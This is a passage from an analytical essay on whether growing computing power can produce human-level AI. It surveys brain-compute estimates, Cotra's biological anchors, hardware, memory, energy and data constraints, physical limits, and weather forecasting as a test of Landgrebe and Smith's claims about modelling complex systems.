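Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer needs a billion instructions a second to match a retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He allowed one byte of storage for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), or 100 terabytes. He expected home computers to reach the brain's power before 2030.

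In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil instead counted the brain's connections, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, is 200 times Moravec's figure, and Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, uses 10¹⁶ for imitating what each brain region does and 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron in detail.

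The estimates therefore span a factor of 100,000. Kurzweil thought errors of this kind would shift his dates by relatively few years, but the shift depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every year, it takes about 17 years to fall by a factor of 100,000. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts the long-run gain in computing per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the same fall takes about 28 years.

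Moravec's date for processing power has held up well. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second, and several times as many at the lower precision that suits neural networks. That is close to Moravec's figure for the brain and very roughly a hundredth of Kurzweil's.

Memory has fallen far behind processing speed. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, about one four-thousandth of what Moravec thought a brain needs. He had noticed that computers had about one byte of memory for every instruction they could carry out in a second, and he assumed that this ratio would hold. On the RTX 4090, it is about 0.0003 bytes per instruction.

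### From operations to competence

Neither forecaster showed that a machine with a brain's power would do what a brain does. Moravec's main evidence was that AI programs had improved when researchers got faster computers. In an exchange on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether a few researchers with supercomputers would then make faster progress than many with small machines. Companies have since tried something similar by concentrating compute in a few laboratories, and their programs have improved greatly. But these laboratories also had better algorithms and far more data, so their success does not show how much hardware contributed.

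Kurzweil thought the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the brain's design, using scanning robots the size of blood cells that he expected by 2030. He also mentioned training neural networks and having them read the world's literature, the approach that produced today's language models.

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objected that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good objection to the idea that speed alone brings intelligence, but it applies less to learned models, because developers use extra compute to train a larger and different program, not just to run the old one faster.

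The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits the early brain-based forecasts with a surprisingly good record, but the record looks worse if it includes Moravec's first attempt. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* argued that engineers could close a millionfold gap between computers and brains in ten years and perhaps achieve human equivalence in the next decade. Moravec later explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he had been thinking of an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars, but nobody funded one.

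### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, changed the question from how much computing a brain does to how much computing it would take to train an equally capable machine. She wanted to predict when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six biological comparisons, or anchors, to guess how many operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has summarised her report.

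| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain, with feedback after up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
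| Long horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved a learner's behaviour. Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor was much too low. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two or three years, that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on a training run would rise to at most 1 per cent of the largest country's output. Her median date was about 2050.

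That now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, traces most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She was roughly right about spending and prices, but she expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and they improved by about 200 per cent. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. In Cotra's forecast, the gap between the largest model of 2020 and transformative AI was about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years to close at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

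Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her forecast. In 2022, she moved her median to 2040. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that the forecasts she had made in January for that year's progress in software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

To get from computing power to competence, she assumed that a large enough network will become competent with enough training. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible at a certain level of computing power, but not that a network trained by current methods will achieve it. To connect the two, she guessed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* pointed out that most of the comparisons behind this guess, such as dialysis machines with kidneys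 and solar panels with leaves, had little to do with machine learning.

Developers have already tested the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, that run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms, or ten times the lifetime anchor. Grok 4 did not bring about a new Industrial Revolution, so the lifetime anchor was too low, as Cotra suspected. The next anchor is still about a thousand times larger than Grok 4's run, a gap that ten-fold annual growth would close in three years.

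### How fast computing grows now

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest single data centre has risen faster than sales, doubling every seven months since August 2024. Compute for training the largest language models has grown faster still, about fivefold a year since 2020.

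Training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips for long, because they can do so only by lasting longer or taking a larger share of all the chips. If the largest run used 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and that share doubled every year, it would reach 80 per cent after four years.

Most of the growth in compute comes from buying more chips rather than better ones. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, compared with a 1.5-fold gain in computing per dollar, which together give almost fourfold growth a year. If budgets stopped rising, compute would double only about every 20 months. They estimate that better algorithms add a gain of about threefold a year, which brings the growth in effective compute to roughly tenfold.

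### Storage is a separate problem

Memory can limit a computer through its capacity or its bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver per second. To write one token, a language model typically has to read all the parameters it uses. Suppose a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters runs on Nvidia's H100, a chip whose memory holds 80 gigabytes and delivers about 3.35 terabytes a second. The chip can read the whole model about 48 times a second, so it writes about that many tokens a second for a single user, although its processor could do the arithmetic for some 7,000. Operators narrow the gap by serving many users at once, because the chip can then use each reading of the parameters for all of them, but each conversation takes up additional memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve together.

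The AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total memory bandwidth of about 70 million terabytes a second, and Epoch AI estimates that this total grows 4.1-fold a year. That rate covers the surge of 2023, whereas the 2.5-fold growth in computing power is for sales since 2024, so the difference between them doesn't show that memory is outpacing processors.

Memory factories expand much more slowly. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, estimated that capacity for making DRAM grows by only 10 to 15 per cent a year. It also said that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes up four times as much of that capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, and that AI would account for nearly 20 per cent of output in 2026. TrendForce (2026) expected demand for high-bandwidth memory to grow by more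 than 70 per cent that year, after more than 130 per cent in 2025.

A shortage followed, and prices of high-bandwidth memory jumped in early 2026. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) reports that makers of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, shipped virtually everything they produced and still could not meet demand.

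AI has so far got its memory largely by taking supply from other buyers, and this cannot continue for long. If AI's use of DRAM capacity grew by 70 per cent a year and total capacity by 15 per cent, AI's share would rise from 20 to about 95 per cent in four years. After that, memory for AI could grow only as fast as manufacturers built factories or learned to fit more data on each wafer, the disc of silicon from which they cut chips.

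### Money and electricity

Spending is already close to what the largest buyers can pay from their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors.

Even willing investors could not sustain the present rate of growth for long. A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has capital costs of about $35 billion. If the cost of such a site rose 2.5-fold every year, it would exceed the annual output of the world economy within nine years.

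A halt in spending would limit the size of the largest models, but a given task would still get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better chips and algorithms alone cut the cost of running a fixed workload by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years.

Electricity is the next constraint. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI put the figure at tens of gigawatts, comparable to what New York State uses.

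More efficient chips offset part of the growth. Walsh cites Koomey's law, the observation that computations per joule have doubled about every 19 months since the 1950s. If that holds while compute grows 2.5-fold a year, AI's power demand grows about 1.6-fold a year. Starting from 20 gigawatts, demand would reach the world's present electricity supply in about eleven years. Growth would slow well before then, because power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

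### Chips and training data

Making an AI chip takes an advanced processor, high-bandwidth memory and a packaging process that joins them. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of that memory and packaging, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor production. Doubling that share three times would bring it to almost 100 per cent. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, Epoch AI expects processor factories to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, as new AI chips move to production lines that also serve other advanced electronics.

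Larger models also need more data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and developers get the best results for their compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. The number of operations is then about 0.3 × D², where D is the number of tokens. For a run of Grok 4's size, D is about 40 trillion. By one widely used estimate, people have written 300 trillion tokens of public text, enough for a run about 54 times larger. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that size two and a half years after Grok 4's release, around the beginning of 2028.

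Genewein and colleagues think that AI models may get past this limit fairly smoothly by training on data they generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world. That works well where a program can check the results. For example, a computer that has the rules of chess can play any number of games against itself. Nobody has a comparably complete model of a negotiation or a friendship, so a machine would have to learn about these from real events, which faster computers can't speed up. The apparent shortage of hardware is therefore partly a shortage of mathematical models, which supports Landgrebe and Smith's argument more than any other limit on growth does.

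### What physics allows

Engineers have often predicted that physics would soon halt progress in chips. Moravec recalled such warnings from the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip measured about 3 micrometres, and from 1996, when they were approaching 0.1. Both times the industry found ways to continue. But in 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer identified a minimum that thermodynamics sets on the energy ordinary computing uses.

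Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. At first the cell has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). After the reset it has only one possible state and its entropy is zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this means that the computer gives off heat of at least

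E = kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, E is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit.

Nvidia's B200, a recent AI chip, uses about 1,000 watts to perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 170 million times Landauer's bound for a single bit. The room for improvement depends on how many bits an operation erases. If it erases only the 16 bits of an old result, efficiency can double about 23 times before it reaches the bound. If it erases 1,000 bits, because the circuit also discards many intermediate results, about 17 doublings remain. At the pace of Koomey's law, 17 to 23 doublings would take 27 to 37 years.

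Conventional chips would have to stop earlier. At an energy of kT ln 2, random heat would flip a switch about half the time. A chip with 100 billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, needs about 90 times that energy per switch to run for a year without such an error. This removes six or seven of the remaining doublings. Conventional chips would reach this limit within a few decades if their efficiency kept growing as it has, although Kurzweil wrote that computing would not approach the ultimate limits of matter and energy this century.

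Landauer's minimum does not prevent human-level intelligence. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which on Moravec's estimate is 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, not much better than the B200. On Kurzweil's estimate, the brain is about 500 times as efficient as the chip, or nine doublings ahead. On either estimate, the brain uses far more energy per operation than the minimum.

Reversible computing could in principle avoid the bound, which applies only to erasing information. An ordinary AND gate turns two input bits into one output bit, so the output does not always determine the inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation reversibly. It saves its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs in reverse to undo the intermediate results instead of erasing them. This method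 needs more storage and more steps, and the machine must run slowly to waste little energy.

A more distant limit also applies to reversible machines. Hans-Joachim Bremermann argued in 1962 that a system with energy E can process at most about E/h bits a second, where h is Planck's constant. Since a mass m has energy mc², a kilogram of matter could process at most c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at this limit for the Earth's whole age, would process about 10⁹² bits. Even that machine could not find Turing's Manchester program by trying all of the roughly 10³⁰¹ candidates.

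## How far has more computing improved weather forecasts?

The weather is a good test of Landgrebe and Smith's premise B2, that nobody can build an adequate model of a complex system. They give the weather as an example of such a system, and meteorologists have modelled it by computer since 1950. Meteorologists also compare their forecasts with the actual weather, so there is a long record of how far extra computing has improved them.

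At the start of the twentieth century, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed using the laws of physics to calculate future weather from present weather. According to *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015), a team in Princeton first tried this on an electronic computer in 1950, using past weather, and forecasters in Stockholm produced the first real-time forecasts in 1954.

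A weather forecasting program divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the wind, pressure, temperature and humidity in each. It uses the Navier–Stokes equations (which describe how fluids move) and the laws for heat and gases to calculate the state of every box a few minutes later. Then it repeats the calculation from the new state. In 2015 the most detailed model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had boxes 16 kilometres wide and needed 1,440 steps of ten minutes for a ten-day forecast. The program uses approximate formulas to represent anything smaller than a box, such as a single cloud.

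### How far ahead chaos allows

No forecast starts from a perfect description of the weather, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If the error at the start is δ and it grows at rate λ, then after a time t it is δ × e^(λt). Let Δ be the typical difference between the weather on two unrelated days. The forecast becomes worthless when the error reaches Δ, which happens at the time

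T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

This is the prediction horizon, after which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. The formula is approximate because the error grows more slowly as it approaches Δ.

Halving δ extends the horizon by (ln 2)/λ, the time an error takes to double, and each further halving adds the same amount. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, reports that errors in the position and strength of storms double about every three days. At that rate, an initial error of Δ/16 reaches Δ after four doublings, so the horizon is 12 days. Halving the initial error extends the horizon to 15 days. A 30-day horizon would require an initial error 64 times smaller than Δ/16.

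This kind of progress is slow but can continue indefinitely. If better instruments and models halved the initial error every ten years, the forecast horizon would extend by three days each decade.

### When each halving adds less

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a set of three equations that behave in this way. In 1969 he argued that the atmosphere is much less predictable, because it contains motions of many sizes. Storms a thousand kilometres across contain clouds, and clouds contain smaller eddies. Errors grow faster in smaller motions and spread from them to larger ones. Lorenz calculated that people could predict a cumulus cloud about an hour ahead, a storm a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

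Suppose that forecasters know the weather perfectly down to the width of a box and nothing about what happens inside it. If they halve the width of the boxes, the remaining errors are in smaller eddies, which take less time to spoil the motions just above them in size. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, explain how much less. Let k be the number of waves that fit into a given distance, so that small eddies have a large k, and let E(k) describe how much energy the motions of that size have. The only way to combine k and E(k) into a time is

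t ∝ 1/√(k³ × E(k))

At small scales the atmosphere's energy falls off roughly as k^(−5/3). That makes t proportional to k^(−2/3). Halving the size of the eddies doubles k, so it multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. Each halving therefore adds only 0.63 times as much to the horizon as the one before:

T = T₁ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = T₁ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 × T₁

If the first term is five days, the total is about 13.5 days, however small the boxes become. The first five terms account for 12.2 of those days.

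Halving the boxes in all three dimensions gives eight times as many, so ten halvings take about a billion times as much computing. In this example, they would extend the horizon from 5 days to 13.4, and all later halvings together would add about two hours. In the simple horizon formula, by contrast, the tenth halving would add as much time as the first.

The ceiling isn't strict in a two-dimensional fluid, where mathematicians have proved that a forecaster can reach any horizon by making the initial error small enough. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether this was true in three dimensions. But Leung and colleagues show that the two-dimensional theorem is no help in practice. If energy falls off at smaller scales as slowly as it does in the atmosphere, the largest initial error that still allows a given horizon shrinks exponentially as the model includes finer detail. The shrinking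 stops only at the scale where viscosity (the internal friction of the air) smooths out the eddies, which is at least ten million times finer than the boxes of a weather model.

Boxes ten million times narrower, about a millimetre wide, would need about 10²¹ times as much computing, even if each halving of the width required only eight times as much. The lowest ten kilometres of the atmosphere contain about 5 × 10²⁷ cubic millimetres, and forecasters would have to measure the air in each. Forecasts therefore could not get past Lorenz's limit with any computer and instruments that people could plausibly build.

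His estimate of the limit, slightly over two weeks, has held up fairly well in studies with modern weather models. However, it applies to day-to-day weather, and slower patterns can be predicted further ahead. In 2015 ECMWF reported skill up to about 27 days ahead for the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of rain that travels around the tropics. Forecasters can predict the sea temperatures linked to El Niño months ahead.

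Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and found that the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They concluded that these large-scale errors, rather than the smallest eddies, may often limit forecasts of regional weather. If so, forecasts are still some way below Lorenz's ceiling, and better observations of large weather systems would improve them.

### What improved the forecasts

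Bauer and colleagues found that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. The computing power available to forecasters had grown about tenfold every five years since the 1980s, so each one-day improvement coincided with about a hundredfold increase in computing power.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares computing power with the accuracy of temperature forecasts by the US weather agency NOAA. The average error three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a fall of about a third of a degree. NOAA's computing power grew by 48 per cent a year, or tenfold about every six years. As in the horizon formula, accuracy improved steadily while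 computing power grew exponentially.

Thompson and colleagues calculate that computing power explains 73 to 94 per cent of the variation in forecast accuracy, depending on how far ahead the forecast is. That probably overstates the effect of computing alone. Satellites, measuring methods and knowledge of clouds all improved over the same decades, and anything that rose steadily would correlate with accuracy. The researchers defend a causal interpretation by pointing out that NOAA tests whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast before it buys a faster computer. Such tests establish that more computing helps, but they don't measure how much of the overall improvement came from it.

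In the 1980s, forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which is mostly ocean and has few weather stations, were much worse than those for the northern hemisphere. After 1999 they were almost equally good. The same computers and models produced both sets of forecasts, so faster machines alone can't explain why the south caught up. Bauer and colleagues attribute the improvement to satellite data and a new mathematical method for using them, which searches for the starting state whose short-range forecast best fits all the observations over several hours.

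Another experiment they describe shows how much a few missing measurements can matter. A forecast for Europe in February 2014 went badly wrong after six days. The researchers traced the error to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast and kept that region close to what had really happened, the error over Europe fell by about half.

Bauer and colleagues think it is hard to say how much each kind of progress contributed, because each depends on the others. For example, the method that made satellite data so useful took more than ten years to develop, but it would have been useless without fast computers because it runs the forecast model about a hundred times to find one starting state. This supports Kurzweil's view that more computing helps people get better models, at least where they already know the basic equations.

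Fast computers also let forecasters estimate how uncertain a forecast is. They run the model about 50 times from slightly different starting states. The more the results spread out, the less predictable the weather is, so users can see when not to trust a forecast. The spread doesn't reveal errors shared by all the runs.

### Models that learn the weather

Until about 2022, nearly all the progress came from explicit models. Since then, companies and weather services have built learned models, such as Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast. In these, a neural network takes the state of the atmosphere as input and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. That prediction becomes the next input, and the process repeats until it reaches the end of the forecast period.

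Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that learned weather models outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures while using orders of magnitude less computing. According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), ECMWF has run a learned model operationally since 25 February 2025 and added a set of 51 learned forecasts with different outcomes on 1 July 2025.

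The energy used by forecasts is hard to compare exactly because no weather service publishes measurements of it. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) estimates it from published running times. If the training of three learned models is spread over a year with four forecasts a day, it adds between 0.025 and 42 kilowatt-hours to each forecast, more than 99 per cent of the total. Running even the most demanding of the three therefore takes less than half a kilowatt-hour per forecast, about as much as an electric heater uses in half an hour.

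This success came as a surprise. One earlier estimate was that forecasting the weather from data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of observations, but the networks learned from about 40. The estimate was sound for a forecaster that searches the records for a day very similar to today and sees what happened next, because the whole atmosphere almost never returns to nearly the same state. It didn't apply to other methods of learning. A neural network learns how the weather changes from one step to the next, and can apply what it learned in one part of the world to another.

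The result counts against Landgrebe and Smith's view that a machine cannot learn a complex system from its past. However, the networks still depend heavily on the explicit, physics-based model that they outperform. They are trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that meteorologists make by combining old observations with a physics-based model, rather than on raw measurements. They also usually start from a state that a physics-based model helped to estimate.

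The other qualification is that learned models do poorly on extremes unlike anything in their training data. Some of the same researchers tested this in 2025 by removing all tropical cyclones of category 3 and above from a network's training data. The network still forecast ordinary weather well but could not forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the network kept some skill at forecasting them there, because its training data still included similar storms from elsewhere. This distribution shift limited the network in much the way Landgrebe and Smith would expect, but only for the rarest events.

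### Accurate forecasts a month ahead?

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. They tested whether slightly different starting states would have produced better forecasts of the weather in 2020, which was already known. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how each number in the starting state affected the later error. For two forecasts on every day of the year, they adjusted the starting state step by step to reduce that error.

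All 732 forecasts improved. Ten days ahead, the mean squared error fell by 86 per cent, and the smallest improvement was 77 per cent. For 61 of the starting times, the researchers adjusted the starting state of the atmosphere so that the forecast fitted the following 32 days. These forecasts had useful skill for 27.5 days and detectable skill for 33. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimating that state, so a forecaster would have had no reason to rule out the adjusted states.

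But almost all of this skill lies within the period that Vonich and Hakim used for the fitting, so it resembles a low training error. The fit isn't trivial, because they could adjust only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as they had to match. That still left them a great deal of freedom, which a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome can't use. In the larger set of forecasts, which they fitted to only 14 days, the error after day 14 grew about as fast as in an ordinary forecast.

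Vonich and Hakim also tried the adjusted starting states in Pangu-Weather. The error in four-day forecasts fell by 21 per cent on average, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Some of the adjustments evidently corrected real errors in the description of the atmosphere. Most of the benefit seems to have come from compensating for GraphCast's faults, although Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data. They leave open whether anybody could find such starting states in time to make a forecast.

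### Better forecasts from less realistic models

Skilful month-long forecasts from GraphCast would be evidence about the atmosphere only if errors grew in GraphCast as they do in the real atmosphere. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested this for Pangu-Weather. They started pairs of forecasts from slightly different states, then repeated this with differences a thousand times smaller. These smaller differences grew very quickly in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather. Palmer concluded that such a model "does not contain the physics of the real butterfly effect".

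Vonich and Hakim found that GraphCast also lacks this rapid early error growth. Because their forecasts followed the real weather, they suggest instead that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. In that case, the atmosphere would be more predictable than Lorenz thought, and the slow error growth in learned models would be realistic. This is hard to judge because the fitting could have made even a model with unrealistically slow error growth follow the real weather.

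Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They used a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables, which represent large weather systems, and 256 fast ones, which represent small disturbances. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail. The networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. Training on all the variables at short intervals reproduced something like the effect, but made forecasts of the slow variables about seven times worse.

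Pangu-Weather showed the same pattern. It consists of four networks, which predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour network did so for only 2.0 days, and its error growth was closer to that of a physics-based model. This comparison is less clear than the one with the simplified atmosphere, because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period and can add more errors of its own.

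The researchers attribute the unexpected accuracy to training on coarse data, which teaches a network the average effect of small motions on large ones without the rapid growth of errors in the small motions. The network therefore has a smaller λ in the horizon formula. Among the networks for the simplified atmosphere, λ was about eight times smaller without the fast variables. This helps to explain the accuracy, but it doesn't make the horizon eight times longer, because a forecast can also fail when the model is wrong.

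This finding poses a problem for Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that partial models fail because of what they leave out. A model that left out most of the system's complexity gave better forecasts for the purpose people had in mind. It was also a worse model of the atmosphere, which could matter for other purposes, such as simulating the climate over decades.

### Turbulence

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith devote a mathematical appendix to the example of turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fast-moving fluid. They write that two 1941 papers by Andrei Kolmogorov raised hopes of understanding turbulence mathematically, and that these hopes "were abandoned".

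The Reynolds number measures how turbulent a flow is likely to be. It is

Re = U × L / ν

where U is the speed of the flow, L its size and ν the viscosity of the fluid divided by its density. For water moving at one metre a second through a pipe ten centimetres wide, Re is about 100,000. In smooth pipes, turbulence usually begins at a few thousand.

In principle, a computer can simulate turbulence directly from the Navier–Stokes equations, but the simulation has to include the smallest eddies. By Kolmogorov's theory, their size is roughly L/Re^(3/4), which is about 0.02 millimetres in the pipe. The number of points needed in three dimensions therefore grows as Re^(9/4). The time steps must also be shorter, so their number grows as about Re^(3/4). The total amount of computation is the product of the two, which grows as Re³.

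Doubling the speed of the water therefore makes the simulation require about eight times as much computation, and a tenfold increase in the Reynolds number makes it require a thousand times as much. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI chips have recently, engineers could raise the Reynolds number of their largest simulation tenfold about every seven and a half years. The wing of an airliner has a Reynolds number in the tens of millions, and the atmosphere's is far higher. This is a severe hardware limit, but growth in computing power overcomes it much faster than a limit where the required computation grows exponentially.

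Engineers rarely need to know where each eddy goes. Someone choosing a pump wants to know how much pressure it takes to push water through the pipe. In 1913 Heinrich Blasius fitted a formula to measurements of smooth pipes, in which friction depends on a factor f:

f = 0.316 / Re^(1/4)

At Re = 100,000, f is about 0.018, which gives a pressure loss of about 9 kilopascals over 100 metres. The formula has two fitted numbers and does not represent eddies. It takes seconds to use and is usually accurate to within a few per cent in the range for which Blasius had data.

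More elaborate approximations calculate the average flow around a car or an aircraft, or simulate the large eddies and estimate the effect of the small ones. They predict drag, lift and the spread of smoke well enough for much practical design. They are less reliable where the flow breaks away from a surface, as when a wing stalls, so engineers still use wind tunnels. Weather models have the same difficulty with turbulence and clouds that are too small to simulate directly. Palmer argues that no fixed formula can represent these consistently, because the large-scale flow does not determine them, and most weather models now include random variations for this reason.

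Kolmogorov's work also had more success than Landgrebe and Smith allow. It predicted that the energy of turbulence falls off as k^(−5/3), although it did not solve the Navier–Stokes equations. Aircraft measurements have found the same slope in the atmosphere, and the factor 0.63 in Lorenz's series comes from it. So mathematics describes some general properties of turbulence well enough to estimate how far ahead the details can be predicted.

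### What the weather implies for B2

Weather forecasting confirms that B2 does not hold for every complex system and every purpose. Weather models have met one requirement after another for decades, even if Landgrebe and Smith count them as only partial emulation.

Lorenz's ceiling supports them on one point, because it shows that the mathematics of a complex system can make further computing almost useless, as they say happens with the mind. But the ceiling applies only to predicting the detailed course of the weather, and the best forecasts took decades of faster computers to come near it. Someone who had concluded in 1950 that more computing would not help would have been wrong for most of a lifetime. People can't foresee a storm a month ahead either, so the ceiling doesn't put machines at a disadvantage.

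The comparison with the brain has a weakness that favours Landgrebe and Smith. Meteorologists knew the basic equations before they had computers, and they have an hourly record of the whole atmosphere covering more than forty years. Neuroscientists have no comparable equations for thought and no such record of a single brain. Although success with the weather shows that complexity alone doesn't prevent people from building a useful model, they may still be unable to build one of the mind.

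## Could growth in computing overtake a mathematical limit?

Faster computers improved weather forecasts for decades, although chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Whether growth in computing could overcome the limit that Landgrebe and Smith describe depends on what kind of limit it is.

One can write a machine's competence at a task as the smaller of two bounds:

competence = min(H(C), M)

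H(C), the hardware bound, is the best result people can get with an amount C of compute, and it rises as C grows. M, the mathematical bound, is the best result the available models and data would allow with unlimited compute.

Suppose two diseases sometimes cause identical symptoms, so a program given only the symptoms can diagnose at most 95 per cent of patients correctly. Suppose also that the program now diagnoses 80 per cent correctly, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds five percentage points. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI chips have recently, it will take about 7.5 years to grow a thousandfold. The program will then reach 95 per cent, and more compute will not improve it further. A blood test that distinguished the two diseases would raise the limit, M, at once.

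In these terms, Landgrebe and Smith claim that M for general competence is below the human level and will stay there. If they are right, no growth in computing will produce AGI. If M is above the human level, it doesn't prevent AGI, and what matters is how fast H(C) rises. M may also depend on C, because people use computers to look for better models.

### What growth in computing buys

The table compares six kinds of limit, assuming that compute grows 2.5-fold every year.

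| Kind of limit | Effect of more compute | Progress at 2.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidable problem, such as the halting problem | Settles more cases, but never gives a general solution | None on the general problem |
| Exponential cost (2ⁿ steps) | n grows as log C | n rises by 1.3 a year |
| Power-law cost (n³ steps) | n grows as C^(1/3) | n rises by 36% a year, or tenfold in 7.5 years |
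| Chaos | The prediction horizon grows as log C at best, sometimes up to a ceiling | For weather, about one day every five years on past experience, up to roughly two weeks |
| Error with a floor | The part above the floor shrinks as a power of C | For text prediction, that part halves in about five years |
| Missing model | Little, until somebody finds the model | Unpredictable |

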